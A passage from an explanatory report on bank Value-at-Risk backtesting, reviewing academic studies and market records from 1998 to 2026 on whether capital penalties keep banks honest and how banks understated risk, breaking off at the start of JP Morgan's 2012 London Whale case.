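Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, were more favourable to the rules. They modelled a bank that chooses both its portfolio and its VaR report over time, and concluded that the requirements can be very effective at limiting the bank's risk and getting it to reveal that risk. It probably helps that their bank is risk-averse, because such a bank minds an unpredictable penalty more than the penalty's average size suggests. In Sizova's model, too, risk-averse banks need smaller penalties to keep them honest. The disagreement with Lucas is therefore partly about how risk-averse banks are. I would not expect a bank with insured deposits and a possible rescue to be especially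 risk-averse, but its managers may be.

Ewerhart (2002), in *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection*, accepted that the multiplier is a weak deterrent but noticed that banks' early reports seemed to overstate their risk. He argued that because the regulator can't tell a prudent bank from a reckless one, it has to keep the chance of default low at all of them. A prudent bank that can't prove it is prudent therefore trades and reports more cautiously than it needs to, and gives up profitable business. Ewerhart concluded that regulators should discourage excessive caution. On his account, the caution comes from the regulator's lack of information, so the high reports aren't evidence that the additions to the multiplier are large enough.

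Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, considered a regulator that can inspect banks as well as penalise them, and concluded that audits should concentrate on the banks that appear safest. A bank that reports high risk has to hold a lot of capital, so it has nothing to gain by overstating its risk. A risky bank that wants to hold less capital has to report low risk, so the false reports will be among the low ones. The Basel backtest applies the same count to every bank, whatever level of risk the bank reports.

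Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, also treated audits as the way to keep banks honest, and took their cost into account. As Sizova describes the models of Prescott and Colliard, the regulator has to choose between saving on audits and setting capital close to its ideal level for each bank, and ends up requiring the same capital from all of the riskiest banks. If required capital rises less steeply with reported risk, a bank saves less by lying, so the regulator can manage with milder penalties or fewer audits. But the requirement then reflects risk less well, which was the banks' complaint about the fixed formula of 1993. Both models concern credit risk rather than daily trading losses, and a bank's loans may take years to go bad.

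A regulator can't make every bank honest just by raising penalties. Ewerhart points out that supervisors have limited power over banks partly because simpler capital rules exist alongside the internal models. A bank that finds the penalties too harsh can give up its model and use the standardised approach. Sizova's model includes a similar limit by requiring that the bank's payoff from taking part not fall below zero.

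### The pre-commitment approach

The Federal Reserve's alternative, which the largest US banks preferred in 1995, did not involve checking the model. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), at the Federal Reserve Board, analysed it in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*. A bank pledges a maximum trading loss for a coming period, and that amount becomes its capital requirement for market risk. In their version, the penalty is a fixed rate for each dollar of loss above the pledge.

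They preferred this to the Basel method for several reasons. A bank's pledge can reflect its managers' judgement and their ability to cut positions when prices move against the bank, which a VaR calculated for fixed positions leaves out. The regulator also doesn't need to judge whether the bank's model is good, which they note it often can't do from the data.

A simple case shows why the penalty could work. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents over the period, and the penalty is $2 for each dollar of loss above the pledge. If the chance of a loss above the pledge is 3%, raising the pledge by a dollar costs 2 cents and saves an expected 6 cents, so the bank should raise it until the chance falls to 1%. At that point another dollar costs 2 cents and saves only 0.01 × $2, or 2 cents, so a pledge with 99% coverage is cheapest for the bank. This is the same balance as in Sizova's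 condition, and unlike the Basel count, the penalty makes a large miss cost more than a small one. The regulator needs to know what capital costs the bank, because at 4 cents a dollar the same penalty would produce a pledge with only 98% coverage.

The bank must also be able to pay the penalty. Suppose a bank has $2 million of capital left and loses $12 million. It is insolvent and its shareholders have already lost everything, so a penalty of $10 million or $100 million makes no difference to them. Kupiec and O'Brien describe the penalty as a put option that the bank has sold to the regulator, meaning a promise to pay if the bank's securities fall below a set value. The regulator can't collect on that promise when the bank is insolvent.

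The penalty is least likely to deter a bank that has decided to "go for broke". Insured depositors don't ask for more interest when the bank takes more risk, so shareholders keep the gains from a big bet and the insurer bears much of the loss. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake and the bank's future business, and the penalty can't raise that limit. Kupiec and O'Brien prove that if a bank can raise capital at no cost and buy securities of unlimited risk, pre-commitment can change its behaviour only if it has profitable loans to make. They add that an ordinary limit on borrowing may fail for the same reason.

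Under more realistic conditions, the penalty did better. In their simulations, a bank with $200 of insured deposits could choose among three possible loans and a risky portfolio of securities. The results depended heavily on which loans were available:

- With fairly safe, profitable loans, the bank avoided risky securities even without a penalty, so pre-commitment changed nothing.
- With a riskier set of loans, the bank put $68 into risky securities and paid out all its own capital to shareholders. A penalty of $1 per dollar of excess loss didn't change this investment. At $2, the bank bought no risky securities and kept $27 of its own capital, and the value of its deposit insurance fell from $9.41 to $1.15.
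- With another risky set, a penalty of $1 was enough to remove the risky securities from the bank's best plan.

The lowest penalty that worked depended on the bank's loans, but $2 would have been enough in all three cases. Kupiec and O'Brien conclude that modest penalties fail when a bank's plans are heavily skewed towards market risk, so a regulator that knows little about a bank's loans would have to risk setting the penalty too high.

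The objection about insolvency applies to the Basel multiplier too. A higher capital requirement next quarter means little to a bank that doubts it will survive this quarter, and research summarised by CFA Institute (2018) found that banks under-report more when their equity capital is low. The Basel test compares results every day, so a supervisor may see exceedances accumulate before the bank fails. A bank that loses more than its pledge in a single period may give no such warning.

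### Evidence from banks' model revisions

Sizova collected data from 17 US, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2019 and looked for signs that the penalties work. If the penalties gave banks a strong reason to improve their models, we would expect banks with more exceedances to revise their models more often and make them stricter.

The 17 banks reported 252 revisions, of which 146 lowered their capital requirements and 96 raised them. Only Deutsche Bank, Société Générale and Toronto-Dominion raised their requirements more often than they lowered them. For the banks that disclosed amounts after 2013, the average reduction in a quarter was about $126 million and the average increase about $52 million. The penalties were small by comparison. Sizova estimates that they required at least $11 million of extra capital per bank per quarter on average, and five of the banks were never penalized.

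On these figures, a bank seems able to gain far more by changing its model than it loses through the multiplier. This is not direct evidence of dishonesty, because a bank whose VaR is too high has good reason to revise it downwards, and exceedances in the sample averaged 0.38 a quarter, when accurate models would have produced about 0.63. The amounts also aren't strictly comparable, because the $11 million is a lower bound for the whole period, while the effects of revisions cover only its later years.

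Sizova estimates that one more exceedance in the past year lowered the chance that a bank changed its model in a given quarter by 10 percentage points, and the chance that it moved to a stricter one by 4 points. This is the opposite of what the Basel Committee intended. But the estimates are weak evidence in either direction, because an earlier draft of the paper, Sizova (2021), which used 19 banks and data up to 2016, reported that banks with more exceedances were slightly more likely to adopt a stricter model.

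To separate the effect of exceedances from the bank's own choices, Sizova predicted exceedances from stock-market volatility combined with the strength of the supervisor's legal powers. This method works only if volatility affects model revisions only through exceedances. That assumption may not hold, because her data show banks moving to stricter models more actively during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, when turbulent markets alone could have led them to do so.

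Sizova also examined how exceedances changed after banks revised their models. A new model was normally associated with about 0.7 times as many exceedances, but with about four times as many when the bank was already subject to a capital addition. Sizova reads this as a sign that the penalty doesn't produce better models. Another possible explanation is that banks face additions mainly in turbulent markets, when even an improved model keeps failing for a while. Her estimates account for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, but not for prolonged turbulence in one bank's particular markets.

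She also tested the effect of a 2013 US rule that required more detailed risk reports. Afterwards the six US banks had about 1.5 times as many exceedances and reported about 35% less risk, relative to the other banks. More reporting requirements evidently did not make the reports more cautious. Better supervision seems to have helped. Banks had fewer exceedances after revisions where there were more supervisors, and supervisors' training appeared to offset some of the poor results among banks whose multiplier already included an addition. This fits the worked comparison, in which the multiplier can't make honest reporting pay without scrutiny.

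### Basel III and the size of the penalty

Sizova argues that Basel III, the post-crisis reforms, made honest reporting less attractive by halving the additions to the capital multiplier. The 2019 market-risk rules cut the addition from 0.40 to 0.20 at five exceedances and from 1.00 to 0.50 at ten.

But the same revision also halved the base multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the penalties are the same proportion of the base as before. Sizova's formula leaves the base at 3. Five exceedances used to raise the requirement by 0.40/3 and now raise it by 0.20/1.5, both 13.3%. Ten still raise it by a third. If the new multipliers applied to the same VaR, the honest bank would need capital of about 1.53 times its true VaR, and the bank with 97% coverage about 1.47 times. The saving from reporting a low VaR and the penalty for it would both be half as large, so the low report would still require less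 capital.

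## How accurate banks' reported risk proved to be

From 1999 to the middle of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS never had a daily loss larger than its 99% VaR. It then had 16 in one quarter, as FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported. Over the whole period of about 2,200 trading days, losses exceeded VaR on 0.7% of days, below the expected 1%, so the bank's VaR was slightly cautious on average. But in the quarter when markets turned, losses exceeded it on about one day in four.

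A bank's 99% value-at-risk (VaR) estimate is accurate on average if losses exceed it on 1% of days over a long period. Staying accurate as risk changes is harder, because the chance of a loss exceeding the VaR must be 1% every day, given what the bank knew the evening before. Banks' records on these two kinds of accuracy were very different.

### Six US banks, 1998 to 2000

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first study to compare large banks' actual VaR figures with their daily trading results. It covered six large US banks, in most cases from January 1998 to the autumn or winter of 2000.

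The six banks together had 18 exceedances in about 4,500 daily observations, when accurate VaR figures would have produced about 45. One bank had none. At five of the six, the average VaR was larger than the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days, and at the most cautious bank it was 3.7 times as large.

Fourteen of the 18 exceedances came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Losses exceeded VaR on 3.6% of days in those three months, compared with 0.1% of days in the rest of the sample. Some losses far exceeded VaR. One bank's average VaR was about two standard deviations of its daily results, and its worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by nearly 17 standard deviations. That bank had three exceedances in the whole sample, so it stayed in the green zone throughout.

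Berkowitz and O'Brien then asked whether a much simpler forecast would have done better. They used a GARCH model, which needs only the bank's past profits and losses and no information about its positions. The model updates its estimate of variance (the square of the standard deviation) every day:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ + b₂ε²ₜ

Here σ²ₜ is today's estimated variance and εₜ is the difference between today's result and the result the model expected. The three constants come from the bank's history. Suppose b₀ is 0.02, b₁ is 0.88, b₂ is 0.1 and today's variance is 1. If the bank has a loss of four standard deviations, tomorrow's variance is 0.02 + 0.88 + 1.6 = 2.5, and the standard deviation is 1.58. The VaR, which is 2.33 standard deviations minus the expected profit, rises by more than half.

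The GARCH forecasts had 46 exceedances, almost exactly 1% of days, although the rate at individual banks ranged from 0.3% to 1.8%. They were lower than the banks' own figures at five of the six banks, so they would have required less capital. In the three months of turmoil in 1998, they had 20 exceedances, against 14 for the banks' models, and the largest excess losses were similar. Their advantage was that they adjusted faster. At four of the five banks that had exceedances in those months, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% from its average over the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%.

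The comparison slightly favors GARCH, because its forecasts for the first 165 days use constants that the researchers estimated from those same days. Most of those days came before the turmoil, and the later forecasts also had an average exceedance rate close to 1%.

In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001), Simone Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, answered the question in the title with "very inaccurate!" He argued that the supervisors' test had no power against models that adapt too slowly. That is a fair description of the test in calm years, but in a long enough crisis, a slow model produces so many exceedances that it can be detected with a simple count.

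### Before and during the financial crisis

Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied six major Canadian banks with daily data from 1999 to 2005. They too found that banks' VaRs were higher than they should have been, according to O'Brien and Szerszen. Their data ended before the crisis, so the study could not show how the cautious figures would perform in it. In a related study of five large banks between 2001 and 2004, Pérignon and Daniel Smith found no evidence that VaR helped to predict how volatile the next day's results would be.

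O'Brien and Szerszen studied the daily VaRs and trading results that five large US banks reported from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Over the whole period, only one bank's exceedance rate differed significantly from 1%. A supervisor who tested average coverage over those years would have passed the other four, even though almost every exceedance happened during the crisis.

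Before June 2007, the exceedance rates at the four banks with enough data were 0.4%, 0.1%, zero and zero. During the crisis, the five banks' rates were 2.7%, 3.4%, 4.0%, 5.1% and 10.0%. In a 250-day year, the lowest crisis rate would produce about seven exceedances and the highest 25.

At the four banks with earlier data, the average VaR during the crisis was about twice its pre-crisis level, but the standard deviation of daily profit or loss rose to about three times its pre-crisis level at two of these banks, seven times at another and sixteen times at the fourth. Three of the five banks kept adjusting their VaRs and had fewer exceedances as the crisis went on. At the other two, VaR increased very slowly despite repeated large losses, and it had no significant relationship with the size of the next day's profit or loss.

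Historical simulation can't be the whole reason for this difference, because two of the three better banks and one of the two worse ones used it.

O'Brien and Szerszen also compared the banks' figures with GARCH forecasts, which they fitted to each bank's profits and losses over the previous two years. Before the crisis, the GARCH VaRs had an average exceedance rate of 0.9%. During the crisis, they had too many exceedances, but fewer than the banks' own VaRs, and the exceedances did not cluster. The improvement was largest at the two worst banks.

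GARCH was worse in some ways. After very large one-day losses, it forecast more volatility than followed. At most of the banks, the bank's own VaR was slightly better at predicting the size of the next day's result, probably because it took account of current positions. A GARCH model of total profit and loss also doesn't show which positions are dangerous, so it can serve as a check on an internal model but could hardly replace one.

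Begley and colleagues show the same pattern in a wider sample of large US, European and Canadian banks. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce an average of 0.63 exceedances a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002 to 2006, 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 in 2010 to 2013. The average over all 497 quarterly reports was 0.54, close to the expected number only because the periods offset each other. At the 2007 to 2009 rate, the average bank would have had about six exceedances a year, which would have put it in the yellow zone.

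The table gives the three sets of results as a share of trading days, for which the target is 1%.

| Study | Calm periods | Turbulent periods |
|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien, six US banks | 0.1% | 3.6% (August to October 1998) |
| O'Brien and Szerszen, five US banks | 0% to 0.4% | 2.7% to 10.0% (from June 2007) |
| Begley and colleagues, US, European and Canadian banks | 0.14% (2002 to 2006), 0.24% (2010 to 2013) | 2.4% (2007 to 2009) |

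Some of the excess exceptions during the crisis may have occurred because banks deliberately understated their risk, since a bank short of capital gains most from reporting a low figure. The low exception rates in calm years are harder to interpret.

### What the caution of calm years shows

One possible explanation is that the penalties worked. Manganelli pointed out that supervisors punish banks for too many exceedances but never for too few. A bank might therefore report a higher VaR than it believes is accurate, to avoid penalties. If so, the calm years would be evidence that backtesting disciplines banks.

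The capital multiplier can't be what persuaded banks to overstate their VaR. Under the 1996 rules, a bank that doubled an accurate VaR figure would need about sixty times as much extra capital as it could save in penalties. A bank would accept this only if it had capital to spare or cared a great deal about the other consequences of a loss larger than its reported VaR.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The most important is fee income, because during most of these years banks compared VaR with results that included fees, commissions and, in some cases, interest.

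At O'Brien and Szerszen's four banks, the average VaR before the crisis was 1.8 to 3.5 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Subtracting each bank's average daily profit from its results, a crude remedy that the Basel Committee once mentioned, lowers the ratios to between 1.1 and 1.3. This rough calculation from published averages overstates the effect of fees, because some of the average profit came from the positions themselves. Even so, income that the VaR was never meant to cover could account for most of the apparent caution.

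The same subtraction gives a more mixed result for the six banks in the earlier study. At the three most cautious banks, VaR would still have been 1.6 to 2.5 times the 1% loss. At two others, it would have been about a third too low, so banks that looked accurate or slightly cautious may have understated the risk of their positions.

Simply adding risks together probably explains much of the remaining overstatement at the three cautious banks. For example, a bank might calculate a VaR of $6 million for its currency positions and another $6 million for its bonds. If the two move independently and follow a normal distribution, their combined VaR is about $8.5 million, because large losses rarely occur in both on the same day. A bank that adds the two figures reports $12 million, which is 41% too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that several of the most cautious banks relied heavily on such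 addition. Regulation encouraged it by requiring banks that calculated VaR separately for each major category of risk to add the results.

They also noticed that the three banks whose VaRs were closest to their actual losses had more experience with these models. This counts against the explanation that banks were cautious because they feared the supervisor, since there is no obvious reason why less experienced modellers would have been more afraid.

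A VaR calculated from a window of past prices adjusts slowly, so it can be too high or too low. The banks in the later study used windows of one to five years, about three on average. Such a VaR stays high for some time after a crisis, which may help to explain the low exceedance rate in 2010 to 2013, when many banks' data would still have included 2008. The slow adjustment explains less of the caution before 2007. When O'Brien and Szerszen applied historical simulation with a two-year window to the banks' own profits and losses, the forecasts were no longer too cautious. Their average exceedance rate before the crisis was 1.4%, slightly above the target. These forecasts adjusted as slowly as the banks' VaRs but took fee income into account.

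This evidence gives the discipline explanation little support. It can't rule out that explanation for a particular bank, because outsiders can't see why the bank's staff chose one assumption over another. But a supervisor who treated several years without exceedances as proof of prudence would often have rewarded a bank for its fee income instead.

Since 2013, US market-risk rules have partly fixed the problem by requiring the banks they cover to exclude fees and similar income from the results used to test VaR. Recent exceedances therefore measure the models' accuracy better than those of the 2000s. The change may also explain part of the rise in exceedances that Sizova found at US banks after 2013, which would weaken her evidence that more detailed reporting rules did not help.

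### Why penalties arrive in bad times

An honest bank's VaR can quickly become too low when volatility rises. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and it uses historical simulation with a 500-day window. Volatility then doubles and stays there, while the bank's positions don't change. The VaR should double too, but the window still consists almost entirely of calm days, so at first losses exceed the VaR on about 12% of days instead of 1%.

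After 60 trading days, 12% of the window comes from the new period, and the VaR has risen by only about 26%. By then the bank should expect to have had about six exceedances, which moves it from the green zone to a multiplier of 3.5 within a quarter.

The bank's capital requirement rises by about 31%, because the 60-day average VaR used in the rules is about 13% higher and the multiplier has also gone up. The bank has to find this capital just after a bad quarter in the markets, when its shares are probably cheap and investors are nervous. If other banks use similar windows, many will be in the same position. They may sell assets or trade less, which can make prices fall further.

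Researchers had warned about this feedback before 2007. O'Brien and Szerszen found some reason to doubt the strongest versions of the argument, because a spiral of forced selling would need VaRs to jump when markets do. Different banks' VaRs did move closely together during the crisis, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, but they rose over months.

The example also supports the penalty, because even with it the bank has about a third less capital than the rules would require of a bank with an accurate model and the same positions. An accurate VaR would have doubled the bank's capital requirement, whereas the slow VaR and the higher multiplier together increased it by less than a third.

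### The relief of 2020

The coronavirus pandemic produced the largest wave of exceedances on record at US banks. They had 207 in the first quarter of 2020, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Bank of America had seven, according to the same outlet's *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*. Seven exceedances would normally mean a multiplier of 3.65.

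Regulators "largely disregarded" the US exceedances because of the emergency. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset a higher multiplier by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out. The European Central Bank temporarily reduced the part of the multiplier that supervisors set according to the quality of a bank's model. An EU regulation of June 2020 then allowed supervisors to exclude exceedances from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

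The case for relief is that the penalty exists to make banks improve bad models, and no model built on past prices could have predicted a pandemic. The pandemic also seems to fit the exception the Basel Committee allowed in 1996 for abrupt changes across markets. Governments wanted banks to keep lending and trading in March 2020, so automatically raising their capital requirements in the same weeks would have been odd.

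After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, risk managers at European banks with large Russian exposures similarly felt that penalties for the resulting exceedances were unjust, FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reported.

The case against relief is that crises provide most of the evidence. Without August to October 1998, the six banks in the first study would have had four exceedances in more than 4,000 observations, and a supervisor could hardly have told a good model from a bad one. In the 2007 crisis, the worst of the five banks had nearly four times the exceedance rate of the best, and blaming the market for every exceedance would have treated the two banks alike.

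A bank whose model reacts slowly can still blame the market, despite the EU's condition about faults in the model. The GARCH results suggest that the design of such a model is partly at fault, since a bank could have used the first few days of turmoil to prepare for the following weeks. In the third quarter of 2020, the pandemic's turmoil was still raising VaR at Bank of America, as Risk.net reported in *Factoring in Covid turmoil amped Bank of America's VAR in Q3*.

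Comparing banks on the same dates is of limited help in separating bad luck from a bad model. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlation between two banks' daily results was mostly below 0.2 and stayed low during the 1998 turmoil. It roughly doubled over five-day periods, so a supervisor would do better to compare banks over the same weeks or months.

The stronger position seems to be that supervisors may postpone the extra capital but should keep the exceedances on record. Requiring more capital can do harm in a crisis, but keeping the count does not, and supervisors need it afterwards to see which models adapted. Deleting the count also gives banks reason to expect the same treatment next time, which weakens their incentive to replace models that adapt slowly.

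The amounts at stake are also smaller than the argument might suggest. Risk.net's *Last orders at the VAR* notes that VaR is only one of several components of the US market-risk requirement. Another is stressed VaR, which uses prices from a past period of severe losses and so doesn't depend on how calm markets have been recently.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Exceedances were again rare at most US banks in the years after the pandemic. JP Morgan had eight of the 14 exceedances in the last quarter of 2021, according to *Top US banks record 14 VAR breaches*. *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic* reports that 34 banks had nine exceedances in the third quarter of 2024. Accurate models would have produced about 22. One of the nine was a Goldman Sachs loss equal to 258% of VaR. The 1998 data also showed few exceedances and some very large losses.

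In April 2025, new US tariffs caused six weeks of unusual volatility. US banks had 34 exceedances in the second quarter, the most since early 2020. JP Morgan had two that quarter and two in each of the previous two quarters. These six exceedances in nine months raised its multiplier to 3.5, the value set for six exceedances in the Code of Federal Regulations' *VaR-based measure* (2014). A bank with an accurate model has six or more exceedances in about 4% of years, so bad luck is a possible but not very likely explanation for JP Morgan's six.

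JP Morgan's penalty added $4.1 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the total to which regulators apply the capital ratio, according to Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*. At the basic 8% minimum, that corresponds to about $330 million of capital, less than three days of the bank's trading revenue, which averaged $139 million a day in that quarter. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* presented the penalty as a Federal Reserve crackdown that would force the bank to hold billions more in capital. People familiar with the bank told the outlet that the penalty follows automatically from the number of breaches, as the US table implies.

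US banks' trading revenue also reached a record that quarter, and Goldman Sachs averaged $119 million a day even though it lost $295 million on the two days when it exceeded its VaR. Volatile markets brought customers as well as losses, so the objection that penalties arrive when banks can least afford them was much weaker in 2025 than in 2020, and regulators had less reason to waive the penalties.

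None of the six largest US banks had an exceedance in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Trading's *Equity, FX swaps at US banks surged to record high in Q3*. Goldman Sachs had one in the fourth quarter, as *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports. In Britain, Barclays had five during 2025, which kept its model in the penalty band.

When volatility returned in the first quarter of 2026, Goldman had three more exceedances, and JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each. Goldman's three raised its multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. With the one from late 2025 and the two from the tariff weeks, Goldman had six in about twelve months, as many as JP Morgan had a year earlier. Risk.net later reported that US exceedances had more than doubled in a volatile third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman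 faced higher multipliers.

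## How banks understated risk and weakened the test

A bank's exceedance count depends on its markets, but also on what the bank reports, what it holds and which results it uses in the test. People often use the word "gaming" for four different practices:

- reporting a VaR that the bank's own staff know is too low
- choosing, among acceptable models, one that gives a low VaR
- taking risks that even an accurate VaR leaves out
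- comparing the VaR with results that make losses look smaller

With enough data, a supervisor can detect a VaR that is too low for either of the first two reasons by counting exceedances, but no amount of data will make the count reveal hidden risks or flattering results.

### Reporting a figure known to be too low

Suppose markets become more volatile, and a bank's risk staff know its VaR should rise from $8 million to $10 million. They could leave last year's volatility in the model and keep reporting $8 million. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a bank can easily under-report VaR on purpose without violating regulations or controls.

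The bank gains mainly from the timing, because it saves capital immediately and faces a penalty only after enough exceedances have accumulated. Begley and colleagues point out that raising equity is most expensive for a bank that has little of it. Such a bank may prefer to risk a penalty in a later quarter, when its finances or the market for its shares may have recovered. It may also avoid the penalty altogether by luck.

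If banks do this, those short of equity should have more exceedances in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues tested this prediction on 497 quarterly reports from 16 commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. They looked at exceedances rather than the VaR itself because a bank short of capital may cut its positions, which lowers its VaR without understating its risk and leaves the exceedance rate at 1 day in 100.

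They first sorted each bank's quarters into four groups by how far its equity was above or below its own average. Banks averaged 1.17 exceedances after quarters in the lowest group, compared with 0.15 after those in the highest. The share with at least one exceedance was 29% for the lowest group and 11% for the highest.

The main analysis compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. This removed the effects of lasting differences in modelling skill and of any shock that raised exceedances equally at every bank. The analysis also controlled for the bank's size and profitability and for volatility in several markets. A fall of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the equity ratio was followed by 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, compared with an overall average of 0.54 per quarter. (The match with the 1.17 above is a coincidence.) Begley and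 colleagues estimate that this increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low.

The VaR-based capital requirement averaged $1.67 billion per bank in 2008, so a 20% understatement would have saved about $330 million. The relationship between lower equity and more exceedances was stronger where banks had more to gain. It was more than twice as strong at banks with large trading operations, and almost twice as strong after a bank's share price fell at least 5% in a quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a fall of one standard deviation in equity went with 4.35 more exceedances.

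### Poor models and clustered exceedances

An honest bank could produce the same pattern. If it was badly prepared for the crisis, its losses would have lowered its equity, and its outdated model would have kept failing in the next quarter.

Begley and colleagues answer this mainly by looking at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the green zone wants to avoid the scrutiny and compliance costs of the yellow zone. A bank already in the yellow zone has borne many of those costs, so another exceedance harms it less. The incentive to report cautiously therefore drops suddenly at the boundary, but there is no reason for the quality of the bank's model to drop there too.

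They counted each bank's exceedances over the previous three quarters. A bank could expect about one more in the next quarter, so three or fewer put it on course for the green zone and four to eight put it on course for the yellow zone. Among banks with two to seven exceedances, those on course for yellow averaged 2.48 more in the next quarter, almost five times the average of 0.50 for those on course for green.

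This comparison is weaker than it looks because it sorts banks by their past exceedances and then compares their future ones, and exceedances cluster even at honest banks. The bank in the earlier example, which uses 500 days of price history when volatility doubles, has about six exceedances in the first 60 days. Its VaR has still not fully adjusted in the next 60 days, so it should expect about three more. That is above the 2.48 in the study, though nobody at the bank has tried to report a low figure. The group above the boundary also contains only 24 observations, compared with 392 below it.

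Begley and colleagues give several replies to the objection that poor models explain their results:

- They moved the boundary to other numbers of exceedances and found no meaningful results. If clustering were the whole explanation, we would expect similar differences at some of these false boundaries.
- When they compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for each bank's own average, being above the boundary still went with roughly 1.2 more exceedances. The raw difference across all the observations was 2.1, so about half of it remained.
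- They left out 2007, when many models were suddenly out of date, and the relationship with equity remained similar. It also remained when they controlled for exceedances in earlier quarters.
- The VaRs of banks with low equity responded less to past stock-market volatility, as they would if those banks were holding down their volatility assumptions. The statistical evidence for this is modest (p = 0.08).

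The false boundaries are the most persuasive reply, though the test could easily miss a gradual increase because there are so few observations at high counts. But the result depends heavily on the crisis. Without the quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the estimated effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero after controlling for bank and quarter.

The study makes a good case that banks short of capital understated their risk more than others during the crisis. Poor models probably explain some of the pattern, but they don't easily explain why it was stronger where the bank had more to gain. The study can't show what anyone at a bank knew. An exceedance is evidence that a figure was too low, and the suspected method was a convenient volatility assumption. Staff may have known the assumption was false, or they may have persuaded themselves it was reasonable.

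A count of exceedances can detect this kind of understatement if it lasts. A bank whose VaR is 20% too low all year has about a one in ten chance of staying in the green zone. But if its VaR is that low for only one quarter and accurate for the rest of the year, the bank should expect about 3.8 exceedances and has about a two in three chance of staying green. Banks gain most from a low figure in a bad quarter, so the shorter understatement may be more common. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's count with the average for all banks in the same quarter, and basing the penalty on how scarce capital is at the time.

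### Choosing a model that gives a low figure

A bank can also get a low VaR without entering any number it believes is false. Suppose it has five defensible models, each right on average but with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10%. If the bank always picks the model with the lowest result, its VaR will be about 12% too low on average, which corresponds to 98% coverage. A reviewer who examined the chosen model would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault lies in how the bank chose it.

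Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected what 17 large banks disclosed about their models between 2002 and 2019. They studied three choices that the rules left to the bank:

- **Simulation method.** A bank can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many random market scenarios, or rely on other methods such as historical simulation.
- **Holding period.** It can calculate the ten-day VaR directly or scale up a one-day VaR.
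- **Data window.** It can use the minimum of one year of past prices or a longer period.

The table shows how reported VaR and exceedances differed with each choice.

| Choice | Reported VaR | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo rather than other methods | 10% to 30% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR rather than calculating ten days directly | at least 13% higher | 70% fewer |
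| More than one year of data | about 50% higher | 38% more |

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the choices that went with a higher VaR. None of the choices had an economically significant effect on a bank's chance of a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceedances a quarter, and it takes 1.25 to reach the yellow zone. A typical bank could therefore have more than three times its usual number of exceedances before its multiplier went up.

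These estimates don't all deserve the same confidence. VaR is a dollar amount that depends on what the bank holds, but the analysis controls for total assets and profitability and not directly for trading positions. Only one bank in the sample, Morgan Stanley, changed the length of its data window, in 2019. The 50% difference therefore comes almost entirely from comparing different banks, some of which may have traded more. The banks with longer windows also had more exceedances, an odd result for a cautious choice. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute it to the crisis, when older data kept calm years in the calculation.

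The holding-period result is also puzzling. Backtesting uses a one-day VaR however the bank calculates its ten-day figure, so this choice shouldn't directly affect exceedances. The 70% difference suggests that banks that disclosed only a one-day VaR also differed in other ways. Because backtesting uses only the one-day figure, it can't catch a bank that calculates its one-day VaR accurately but then uses a lenient method to convert it to a ten-day figure.

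The evidence on Monte Carlo simulation is more convincing because a higher VaR went with fewer exceedances. The published version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks with a less strict simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. The size of their trading books does not easily explain this. But Monte Carlo is expensive and difficult to run, so a bank short of money might avoid it for reasons unrelated to capital requirements.

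Supervisors must approve major changes to a model, which seems to limit this practice. Among the 252 approved changes that Sizova also used in her study of penalties, banks with low equity were less likely than others to move to a stricter model but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues infer that supervisors rejected some requests for looser models. That is plausible, but the data contain only approved changes, so they can't show whether banks made such requests or how many were rejected. Banks with low and high equity also chose more similar models where there were more supervisors per bank.

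A supervisor can detect a lenient model by counting exceedances, but any single choice is likely to understate risk only slightly. If a bank takes the lowest of five results, a single year's count would miss it almost half the time. The supervisor would learn more by asking which other models the bank tried, and what results they gave, than by counting for another year.

### JP Morgan's change of model in 2012

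The best-documented case of a bank using a convenient risk model is JP Morgan's. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. Newspapers called Bruno Iksil, a trader in the office, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

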